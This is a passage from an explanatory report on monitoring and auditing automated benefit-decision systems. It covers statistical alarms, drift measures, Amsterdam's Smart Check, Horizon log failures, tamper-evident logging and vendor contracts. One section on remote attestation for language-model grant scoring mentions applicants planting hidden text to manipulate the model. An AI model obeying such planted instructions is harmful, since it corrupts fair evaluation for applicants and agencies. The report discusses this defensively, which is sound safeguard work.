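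Release 42 raises the expected denial rate to 22%, which is still below the upper limit of 22.7%. Because of random variation, the observed rate would exceed that limit on about 23% of days, so the agency would wait 4.3 working days on average for an alarm. There is a 7% chance that ten working days would pass without one, and by the end of those ten days the system would have wrongly denied 400 households.

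A separate chart for three-person households works much better. The agency decides about 300 of their applications a day and normally denies 60, or 20%. With n = 300, sigma is 2.3 points and the upper limit is about 27%. Release 42 raises the day's denials to 100, or 33%. The chance of an alarm on the first day is about 99%, because the same 40 wrongful denials are no longer mixed with 1,700 unaffected applications.

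The formula assumes that cases are independent and that the underlying rate is stable. Denial rates may vary with the day of the week, holidays or a push to clear a backlog. If the agency's past records show a daily standard deviation of 1.3 points instead of 0.9, the upper limit for all applications should be 23.9%. If the true rate were 22%, the daily rate would then exceed that limit on only about 7% of days. Comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays can remove some of the day-to-day variation.

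The normal rate should come from a period that staff have checked and stay fixed until someone approves a new one. If software recalculated it every night from the last 20 working days, a month of release 42 would make 22% the normal rate, and alarms would become rarer while the wrongful denials continued.

### More charts, more false alarms

An agency can't know in advance which group a fault will affect, so it might keep a separate chart for each of six household sizes, 20 offices, 12 reason codes, eight languages and four types of application. If these 50 charts were independent and all used three-sigma limits, at least one would give a false alarm on about one working day in eight.

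The agency can reduce false alarms by widening the limits. With four-sigma limits, the 50 charts together would give a false alarm about once in 300 working days. The upper limit for three-person households would rise to about 29%, and the rate under release 42 would still have a 93% chance of crossing it on the first day.

Very small groups are a bigger problem. Each of the 20 offices decides about 15 applications a day from three-person households and normally denies three. Release 42 raises that to five, but an office would have to deny eight to cross its three-sigma limit of about 51%, which would happen at a given office on only 9% of days. Household size, reason code and release number make useful groups because faults in rules tend to affect particular sizes, codes or releases. Combinations such as household size by office are better suited to a weekly or monthly chart.

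### A cumulative sum for small, lasting shifts

A control chart considers each day separately, so it ignores the fact that yesterday's rate was also a little high. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − (m + k))

Here x is the day's number of denials, m is the normal number, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the increase the agency wants to detect. The chart gives an alarm when S passes a threshold, h. For the fictional agency, m is 400 and one sigma is about 18 denials. To detect a lasting rise of 18 denials a day, the agency could set k at 9 and h at 90, or about five sigma.

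Suppose the cumulative sum starts at zero and the agency denies 438, 447 and 436 applications on the first three days of release 42. All three counts are below the control chart's limit of just under 454, but the cumulative sum rises to 29, then 67, then 94, passing its threshold on the third day.

The CUSUM's advantage is larger for smaller faults. If an error caused 18 wrongful denials a day, the control chart would take about 40 working days on average to give an alarm and the CUSUM about ten. In the extra 30 days or so, more than 500 households would be wrongly denied benefits. With these settings, the CUSUM would give a false alarm only about once in four years.

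That estimate depends on a stable baseline, though. If a change in the local economy added ten correct denials a day, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about six weeks on average. Staff would then have to decide whether to investigate further or approve a new baseline.

### Measuring drift

Denials are the end of the process, but the agency can also monitor the data going in. The population stability index (PSI) compares the current distribution of a value, such as income, with an earlier one. Staff divide the values into bands and calculate:

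PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

For each band, e is the earlier share of cases, a is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Σ is the sum over all bands. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

For the earlier example of a wage database that switches to two-week pay figures, the calculation might look like this.

| Monthly income recorded | Earlier share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
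|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | 20% | 55% | 0.354 |
| $1,000 to $1,999 | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| $2,000 to $2,999 | 30% | 4% | 0.524 |
| $3,000 or more | 20% | 1% | 0.569 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 1.476 |

A PSI of about 1.48 is far too large to ignore. But release 42 would leave the PSI for income unchanged, because only the income limit has changed. Drift measures can also miss a change in the relationship between the data and the right answer, such as one caused by a new exemption for students.

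Small samples can produce a high PSI by chance. With ten bands and 50 current cases, the index would average about 0.18 even if nothing had changed. The formula also fails if a band is empty, so staff need to choose bands that contain enough cases.

### What a low override rate means

Suppose that before release 42, the fictional agency's caseworkers override eight of the system's 400 denials a day, or 2%. The release adds 40 incorrect denials a day that look correct on screen, and caseworkers accept them all. The override rate falls to 1.8%, and a manager who uses it to measure accuracy would conclude that the system had improved.

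Caseworkers may have a low override rate because the tool is accurate or because they defer to it. They may also lack the time or information to disagree, or have to write a long justification each time they do. The agency can learn more by giving staff test cases with known errors. A low override rate in real work is reassuring if they catch 45 of 50 errors, but not if they catch only five. The agency can also have a second caseworker decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation, then compare the results.

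High override rates are ambiguous too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that randomly gave some caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment program for each job seeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions. That alone doesn't establish whether the suggestions were bad or the caseworkers were wrong to ignore them.

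Staff who review only the cases a tool flags will also miss the errors it doesn't flag. The model described earlier flags 270 of 2,000 cases and catches 80 of the 100 errors. Reviewing all 270 would still miss the 20 errors among the other 1,730 cases.

Staff could estimate how many errors the tool misses by reviewing 100 random unflagged cases a day. After ten days they would expect to find about 12 errors in 1,000 cases, which suggests that the tool misses about 20 errors a day (plausibly 11 to 36) and therefore finds about 80% of all errors (69% to 88%). Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged cases mixed together without labels, since they may check a case less carefully if they know the tool didn't flag it.

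### Setting thresholds and answering alerts

The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how much work a false alarm creates. If the agency used a two-sigma limit for its overall denial rate, the chance of catching the fault in release 42 on a given day would rise from 23% to 59%. The alarm would come 2.6 days sooner on average, which would spare about 100 households a wrongful denial. This chart would also produce about 11 false alarms a year. If each took an analyst an hour to dismiss, the earlier detection would be worth the work. Two-sigma limits on all 50 group charts would not be worthwhile, because they would produce more than two false alarms a day.

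Too many alerts can make staff stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One study found that it flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. An agency should record how many alerts staff investigate and how many lead to a correction, and change the alert threshold if most investigations find nothing.

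Every alert also needs a named person who will answer it and has the authority to act. A simple plan for the fictional agency might look like this.

| Level | Trigger | Who answers | Deadline | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Overall denial rate passes two sigma | Duty analyst | Next working day | Look for a recent change in the change log |
| Minor | CUSUM passes 90, or PSI for income passes 0.25 | Duty analyst and program manager | Same day | Check ten affected cases by hand |
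| Major | A group's denial rate passes four sigma, or reviewers find two wrongful denials with the same cause | Eligibility director or named deputy | Two hours | Hold the affected denials |

*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) describes an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV's board had known of the analysis since December, but the social affairs minister called for a thorough investigation only after journalists reported it. The analysis had already found the disparity, so a better chart would not have helped.

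In the other, less clear-cut case, the Dutch benefits service still uses an algorithm that the national auditor criticized in May 2025, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The algorithm finds parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit so that the service can offer them personal help. The auditor worried that staff who investigate misuse could read notes from those conversations. Stopping the algorithm might leave some parents without help, since it found most of the 1,800 or so who had accepted the offer by June 2024. Restricting access to the notes would address that worry without ending the program.

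### When to pause automated denials

A pause can apply to only some decisions. The fictional agency could keep approving applications and hold only the denials of three-person households that failed the income test. It sends denial letters the day after each decision. If software updates the charts every evening, the director could hold the first day's letters before any household received one.

Staff would then check ten of the held denials of three-person households, chosen at random, against the official income limit. Release 42 would make 40 of the 100 denials in this group wrongful, so the chance that all ten would be correct is only 0.6%. Staff would probably find the cause within an hour. If all ten were correct, they could release the letters the next morning, and the delay would do little harm.

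The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, written for states and software developers, recommends a similar approach for individual cases. When data are missing or contradictory, the system should pause, ask for clarification or send the case to a person, and never deny by default. The guide also advises states to prohibit fully automated denials, block denials during an active appeal, and restore coverage quickly after an error. Its safeguards for missing or contradictory data would not catch release 42, because the household's data are complete and consistent.

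Pausing denials makes applicants who don't qualify wait longer for an answer, and legal deadlines limit how long the agency can hold a case. Pausing terminations costs more because the agency keeps paying some people who no longer qualify. In food aid, those overpayments also raise the payment error rate, so managers have a financial reason to keep terminations running. The agency should therefore write its rule for pausing in advance.

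An agency that pauses the system needs a rule for restarting it. Staff should identify the cause of the pause, correct it, rerun the held cases, and get approval for the restart from someone who did not make the correction. The change log should record both the pause and the restart.

### Australia's monitoring standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) makes many of these practices either requirements for meeting the standard, marked "must", or recommendations, marked "should".

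The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* recommends that agencies define alert thresholds, severity levels, and who receives an alert and how, for example by text message or email. *Statement 38* requires agencies to test the system periodically after deployment, monitor drift and error rates, and make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Agencies must also monitor unintended consequences. Suggested methods include giving people ways to contest outcomes and checking whether some groups are missing from the data because they don't use the system.

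Agencies must also monitor how people work with the AI. According to the standard, surveys may be cheaper, but interviews and watching staff use the system could provide better insights. Watching staff is useful for interpreting override rates because an observer can see whether a caseworker opens the pay stubs before accepting a recommendation.

Another requirement is to introduce changes in phases. If the fictional agency first used release 42 for only a quarter of its applications, the system would wrongly deny ten households a day instead of 40. With the smaller sample, a three-sigma chart for three-person households would have about a 45% chance of detecting the fault on the first day, down from 99%. The phased release is still better, because it would wrongly deny an average of about 22 households before the alarm, compared with about 40.

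The standard recommends automatic rollback after a "pre-defined critical failure," which means the system returns to its last stable version without waiting for a person. For other failures, people should analyze the problem and decide what to do. Every agency must also have a process for ranking incidents by severity, finding their root causes and preventing them from recurring.

The standard contains no formulas or numerical limits, so an agency could meet it with thresholds too wide to catch anything. The Digital Transformation Agency "encouraged" other agencies to begin applying it, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*. According to the introduction to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard*, the standard covers AI used for administrative decisions but not "automated decision-making" or robotic process automation, although agencies can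 choose to apply it to them. A fault in an ordinary rules engine, like the one in release 42, would probably fall outside its scope.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model for bias, changed it, and monitored it on real applications. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a risk model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were already picking out applications themselves, but more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

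Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postal codes. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

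The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation worthy," whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The labels also depended on subjective judgments, so the model could learn any bias in the earlier investigations.

The city disclosed its code and ran tests for journalists on data it could not legally share. The table shows results for the city's original model. A true positive (TP) is a flagged application that warranted investigation, a false positive (FP) is a flagged application that did not, and a true negative (TN) is an application that the model correctly did not flag.

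| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | FP / all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since flags on them were more likely to be wrong. Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable because the investigations could be intrusive, with requests for bank statements and even home visits.

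The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

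To correct the model, the city changed the weight of each training case. Among applications that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not warrant investigation. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

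A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling trade-offs between fairness measures mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true rates differ. But reweighting doesn't give a model any new information about applicants, so it is more likely to improve one measure at the expense of another.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, recommended that the city end the experiment. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response to the council's concerns but went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July or August according to the city's own accounts, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

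The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had planned, and about the same share of its flags were correct as under the old process. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low for real applications, which contained far fewer problem cases than the training data. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it would not have shown why the bias had reversed.

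The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives more evidence for its view, including published data, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The disagreement about bias may come partly from the small sample. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Even if the model treated both groups equally, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in six. The reversal was a good reason for concern, but the pilot may have been too small to establish a lasting bias.

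It is also unclear whether the city could properly compare the model's choices with those of staff. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them, which would not show what staff would have chosen on their own. It mentions no random check of unflagged applications, so the city may not have known how many errors the model missed.

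In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but could not say definitively that it did not discriminate. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

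Amsterdam's decision to stop was defensible, because the city had made fairness a condition of continuing and could not show that the model was fair. But the city then went back to relying on caseworkers, and its analysis had found that their choices were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

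## Protecting the record and controlling access to it

Charts, audits and appeals all depend on the logs. After someone discovers the fault in release 42, the manager who approved it could edit the change log to add an eligibility test that never took place, or delete the entry. A crash could have stopped the system from writing some entries. The vendor might hold the only copy of the log and limit what the agency can see. A thief could copy the wages and addresses of thousands of poor households. Methods that expose altered entries do little about missing ones. Keeping more data for auditors also makes a theft more harmful.

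Several of these problems affected Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office. Horizon is not a benefits system, but a public inquiry has published detailed evidence about its records. In 2015 the Post Office told Parliament that nobody could edit or remove a transaction once a branch had recorded it, but later admitted that this was possible, Computer Weekly reported. Fujitsu's support staff could change branch accounts remotely and hide the changes from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*.

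Fujitsu's 1999 contract required an audit trail that "cannot be altered or deleted." In August 2000, backup tapes failed at both data centers, which left a six-day gap. According to Patterson's *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (2023), the company discovered the gap nine months later, while retrieving data for a Post Office investigator. A courier then lost one of the tapes. Fujitsu eventually used other archives to reduce the gap to one day.

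### Hashes and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor who has an old hash of a denial record can therefore hash the record again and compare the two to see whether anyone has changed it.

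If the agency stores each hash beside its record, however, someone who alters the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes the limit in entry 500 from $2,500 to $2,900, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 501, and the mismatch continues to the end of the log. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate every later hash, but a laptop could do that for a year of the fictional agency's records in about a minute.

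Removing the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. The hash-chain check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that can see a user's shared screen, accepts a log with its last entries removed, or an empty log. A chain is useful as evidence only if someone outside the agency holds a recent hash from it.

### Merkle trees

An auditor checking one October denial against the last hash of the year would need every later entry in the chain, including other households' data. A Merkle tree avoids this. To build one, the agency hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. The root represents the whole log, so changing any entry changes the root.

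Suppose a log has eight entries, and the fourth records the denial of benefits to the parent with two children. The auditor already has the root and can check that entry as follows.

| Step | The agency supplies | The auditor calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 4 | Hash of entry 4 |
| 2 | Hash of entry 3 | Hash for entries 3–4 |
| 3 | Hash for entries 1–2 | Hash for entries 1–4 |
| 4 | Hash for entries 5–8 | Root for entries 1–8 |

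If the result matches the root, entry 4 was in the log in this form when the agency calculated the root. The auditor needed only three extra hashes and saw nobody else's record.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that proving an entry is in a log of N entries takes log₂ N hashes, one for each level of the tree below the root. Doubling the size of the log therefore adds one hash to the proof. The fictional agency makes 500,000 decisions a year. Since 2 to the 19th power is 524,288, proving that one of those decisions is in the year's log takes about 19 hashes, or 608 bytes.

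A related calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. For 500,000 entries, it needs at most 20 hashes under the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling). That document describes public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check websites' identities. *Right to History* (2026) reports that such logs now cover billions of certificates.

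Tamper-evident logging is also fast enough for the fictional agency, which makes only 2,000 decisions a day. The tree that Crosby and Wallach tested in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* handled more than 1,750 events a second.

### Publishing the root

Each evening, the agency could send the day's root to the state auditor, who would publish it. Nobody could then alter that day's entries without creating a mismatch with the published root. An employee could still change entries made since the last publication, so publishing hourly would leave less time for tampering than publishing nightly. Crosby and Wallach's method protects only events logged before the person or system keeping the log becomes untrustworthy. After that, new entries can be false when they are first recorded.

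The body that holds the roots should have no stake in the outcome. Amazon's CloudTrail service adds integrity checks to cloud logs but requires customers to trust Amazon, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that such trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. The same problem would arise if a benefits vendor kept both the log and its roots. Everyone also needs to see the same root. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so an agency could in principle give one history to an auditor and another to an appeal judge. Publishing the root in one place would expose this, provided the auditor and the judge both checked their copies against it.

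Many systems issue a decision first and write the log entry in the background, so a crash between those steps loses the entry before anyone can hash it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a prototype that can wait until an entry has reached storage, then return a signed receipt with a sequence number. Waiting cut its capacity on one computer from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. Even at the lower speed, it could log all of the fictional agency's decisions for a day in less than nine seconds, so the agency would have little reason to risk losing entries.

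A receipt number printed on the denial letter would let a household demand the matching entry, and a missing sequence number would reveal a gap. Beshane acknowledges that a dishonest operator with the signing key could still leave out entries before sealing a batch.

### Checking that the log is complete

Even a perfectly protected log would have preserved the wrong $2,500 limit for the parent with two children. Hashes and published roots can reveal changes to logged entries, but they can't show that the system logged everything or that the entries were true. Checking whether an entry is true requires outside evidence, such as the original pay stubs or the official income table.

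The agency can check that its log is complete by comparing it with records from systems that do not depend on the log. Suppose a crash on 6 October, while release 42 is in use, stops the system from logging 12 denials. The next day's comparison might look like this:

| Record | Separate system | Decision log | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications decided, from the case system | 2,000 | 1,988 | 12 |
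| Payments approved, from the state treasury | 1,560 | 1,560 | 0 |
| Denial letters, from the printing contractor | 440 | 428 | 12 |

Software should match individual decision numbers as well as totals, because one missing entry and one duplicate would cancel out in the totals. The systems also need to be separate. If the printing contractor worked from a list taken from the decision log, the 12 households would be missing from both records and would receive no letter.

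Certificate Transparency encourages completeness because browsers can refuse certificates that are not in a log. A benefits agency could similarly block any payment or denial letter that lacks a log receipt. This would prevent unlogged actions, but it would not catch an application that the system lost, because there would be no payment or letter to block. The agency should therefore give every applicant a number on arrival and search each night for applications that have passed the legal deadline without a decision.

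### Commitments to secret rules

An agency may have a good reason to keep some rules secret, such as those it uses to choose cases for fraud investigation. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that agencies publish cryptographic commitments to such rules. The paper compares a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the document and the agency can't replace it.

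In a simple version, the agency combines the file containing its fraud rules with a long random number, called the opening key, on 1 October. It hashes the two together and publishes the result. If a household challenges an investigation the following March, the agency gives the court the file and the key. The court repeats the calculation, and a match with the published result proves that the agency had those exact rules on 1 October and did not rewrite them after the complaint.

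The random number is needed because a plain hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If the agency published the hash of a household's monthly income, anyone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and find the match almost instantly.

Kroll and colleagues also propose that the agency commit to the data and the outcome in each case, then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify a statement without learning the facts behind it. The proof would show that the committed rules, applied to the committed data, gave the committed outcome. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* reports that related methods for overseeing secret surveillance orders ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal courts.

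An agency could still destroy the opening key or refuse to hand it over. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file. They stress that the method shows only that an agency applied its announced rules consistently, not that the rules are lawful or fair.

With release 42, if the agency had committed to table 18 in July and had to prove that each denial followed it, the first denial based on the $2,500 limit would have failed the check. But if software had automatically made a new commitment for every release, table 17 would have become the committed policy and all 40 wrongful denials a day would have passed. Income limits are public, so an agency can publish the whole table and let anyone check it. Commitments are more useful for rules that it cannot publish.

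### Remote attestation for AI tools

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes remote attestation for public agencies that use language models to help score research proposals. Bicakci considers an alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, too slow for large language models. Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's operator should not be able to see or change what happens inside.

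Before scoring begins, the processor hashes the model, the scoring criteria, the prompt and the software that runs them. It signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares the signed result with a list of approved hashes that the agency published earlier. The system hashes each proposal both as submitted and after removing hidden text, which an applicant might have added to manipulate the model. It then scores the proposal and signs the output before releasing it. An auditor can use the hashes, signatures and output to check which model read which document and whether anyone changed the score afterwards.

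A benefits agency could also use attestation for a tool that reads case files. An agency whose vendor runs the model usually has to trust the vendor about which version read a file. Attestation could provide evidence from the hardware instead, although the vendor would have to cooperate.

Bicakci's paper analyzes the design against six threats, including tampering with scores and use of the wrong model, but presents no prototype, test data or measurements, so the system's cost and speed in a working agency are unknown. Even if the system worked as designed, it would not show that the model was accurate or unbiased, that the scoring criteria were sound, or that the cleaning step had caught every hidden instruction. The system also depends on the chip manufacturer's security.

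An agency that maintains the list of approved versions by itself also has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci recommends giving that job to an independent body. This matters for benefits as well, because if an agency approved a faulty prompt, every bad flag the prompt produced would still have a valid attestation.

### Keeping enough, but not too much

In July 2024, someone used a Deloitte account to enter RIBridges, the system Rhode Island uses for public benefits and health insurance. The intruder accessed 28 systems over the next few months and copied many files in November. The breach affected 644,401 people, according to the State of Rhode Island's *Third-Party Findings on RIBridges Data Breach Released* (2025). Some had never applied for benefits, but their details were in files the state had shared with federal agencies for verification.

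Such a theft can be especially harmful to people who have little money to absorb a fraud and can't choose another provider. A decision log must still hold enough data to explain a denial, so the agency should decide field by field what an auditor would use. The log should include the wage record that led to the denial, for example, but not the other records in the same file. Once staff have confirmed the matches, the system can delete the details of people who never applied.

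The agency can also store identities separately from decisions. The log would identify the parent's household only by a random number, and a separate system with different administrators would hold the key linking that number to a name and address. A thief who copied only the log would get incomes and outcomes but no direct identifiers. Scanned pay stubs and letters contain names, so they belong in a third, encrypted store. This arrangement reduces the risk, but the log is still not anonymous, because a neighbor might recognize a household of nine in a small town.

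Hashed Social Security numbers are a poor substitute for random identifiers, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a laptop could hash them all within minutes.

Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log changes its root, so the log should hold only a commitment to the personal data, with the data and its opening key stored elsewhere. When the deletion date arrives, staff destroy the data and the key, along with any backup copies. The commitment stays in the log and the old roots still match, but nobody can recover the household's income from the commitment. The agency should also log the deletion so that an auditor can distinguish it from a loss.

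Caseworkers also have privacy interests, because the log records how long they spend on each file and how often they disagree with the software. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public input into AI systems, warns that signed entries create privacy and coercion risks, and allows people to sign under pseudonyms. A benefits agency could likewise use staff codes and reveal a name only for an appeal, an audit or a misconduct investigation. It should also forbid managers to rank staff by review time. Ranking might lead caseworkers to rush, or to leave files open on screen to appear careful, and the times would then be useless as evidence.

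### How long to keep it

The statutory retention period is a minimum. The agency should keep each record until that period, the appeal period, and any audit that could cover the decision have all ended. It should also suspend deletion when it discovers an error or someone sues. After finding the fault in release 42, for example, it should keep the records of every income denial of a three-person household since 1 October until it has corrected all of those denials.

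Change-log entries need to be kept longer than decision records, because one setting can affect decisions for years. If an agency keeps decision records for six years, it should keep the change-log entry for a risk threshold until six years after the last decision made using that threshold.

The Post Office and Fujitsu raised Horizon's retention period from 18 months to seven years in January 2004. They suspended deletion in 2014, and the surviving archive begins around June 2007. It therefore doesn't include the branch records of Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office took to court. When the inquiry asked for the original data from 2 February 2004, Fujitsu searched its other files and found a CD for the same branch, but it covered only 12 March to 2 April.

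Keeping all records indefinitely would have preserved that evidence, but a benefits agency that did this would still hold the financial details of people who received food aid for three months decades ago. A better compromise is to delete most personal data on schedule, keep the change log and totals permanently, and suspend deletion as soon as a pattern of complaints appears.

### Who may see the record

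| Role | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Files assigned to them | No searching for other people |
| Claimant or representative | Their own record | Another person's data removed |
| Appeal judge | The full record of the case under appeal | Other cases only when relevant |
| Monitoring analyst | Decisions, reasons and versions for all cases | No names or addresses |
| Auditor | Any record within the audit, including identities when needed | Cannot edit |
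| Vendor engineer | Error reports and test data | Real cases only with approval, for a limited time |
| Log administrator | Storage and backups | Cannot read personal data or delete entries alone |

Each time someone opens a record, the system should log their identity, the time and the reason. Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* requires the Post Office to state whether a request relates to an investigation of a postmaster or post office worker, and whether the data will support a claim for financial redress. A benefits agency could use similar questions to distinguish an appeal from a fraud inquiry. People whose access is logged should not be able to edit the log.

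Someone also has to review the access log. An employee who opens 300 files in an evening or looks up a former partner should trigger an alert. In Rhode Island, the theft set off hundreds of firewall alerts that went unnoticed, according to Ocean State Media's *RIBridges Firewall Worked. But Forensic Report Says Hundreds of Alarms Went Unnoticed*. The intruder used a real account, so role limits alone would not have identified an impostor. Investigators could not determine how the intruder got the account's credentials or whether the intruder had bypassed multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, according to Going Concern's *Investigation Finds It Was Deloitte Credentials*.

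### What to put in a vendor contract

A vendor may run the software, another company may supply the model, and the agency may write the prompts. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes shared identifiers that connect each organization's records, because no single organization controls the whole process. A benefits agency's own decision log must therefore include the vendor's exact model version. The contract should require the vendor to supply it and should include the following terms. The time limits are examples.

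| Subject | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| Ownership and export | The agency owns the logs and receives a complete copy every night in a documented format, with no limit or charge per query |
| Model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of planned changes and reports emergency fixes within a day, with the new version number and test results |
| Old versions | The vendor keeps each version usable until the records of decisions made with it reach their deletion dates, or deposits a copy with an independent custodian |
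| Auditor access | Auditors and their experts can inspect code, settings and tests under a confidentiality agreement |
| Security | Vendor staff use individual accounts with multifactor authentication, and the vendor reports a breach within a day |
| Handover | The vendor exports all logs and code lists, and the agency confirms that it can read them and replay old cases before making the final payment |

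Horizon shows why the first term matters. Under Fujitsu's *Network Banking Management of Prosecution Support* (2005), the Post Office could make 720 audit queries a year, with no more than 60 in a month. Each query covered up to 31 days of records from one branch. With three months' notice, the Post Office could raise the yearly limit to as many as 1,500. Under the basic terms, the fictional agency would use a third of its monthly allowance to get October's records from its 20 offices. A witness statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) also describes charges linked to the number of queries.

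The contract should also specify which fields the export contains. Fujitsu's standard extract included user IDs, times, products and sales values. Patterson could not confirm that this data alone was enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

Auditors also need the evidence behind a vendor's assurances. In the exchange published as *Email from Steven Browell to Chris Breen and Chris Morris*, a Post Office manager asked Fujitsu for the records behind its assessment of the audit system so that the Post Office could do its own analysis. A benefits agency should have a contractual right to this kind of evidence.

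A vendor can't always promise access to old versions, because the company that supplies its language model may retire one. When the vendor can't promise access, the contract should require enough notice before a model is retired for the agency to run a fixed set of test cases and save the results. Auditors couldn't later test new variations of a case on the old model, but the saved results and the stored outputs from real cases would give them some evidence of how it behaved.

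Handover terms are hardest to negotiate at the end of a contract, when the agency may depend on the vendor to keep paying benefits. Branches were still using Horizon, and the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu, six years after a court case established that the system's errors caused shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. An agency should therefore rehearse the export every year. After the final transfer, the vendor should delete its own copies, unless a court or auditor needs them.

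### Meeting vendors' reasons for secrecy

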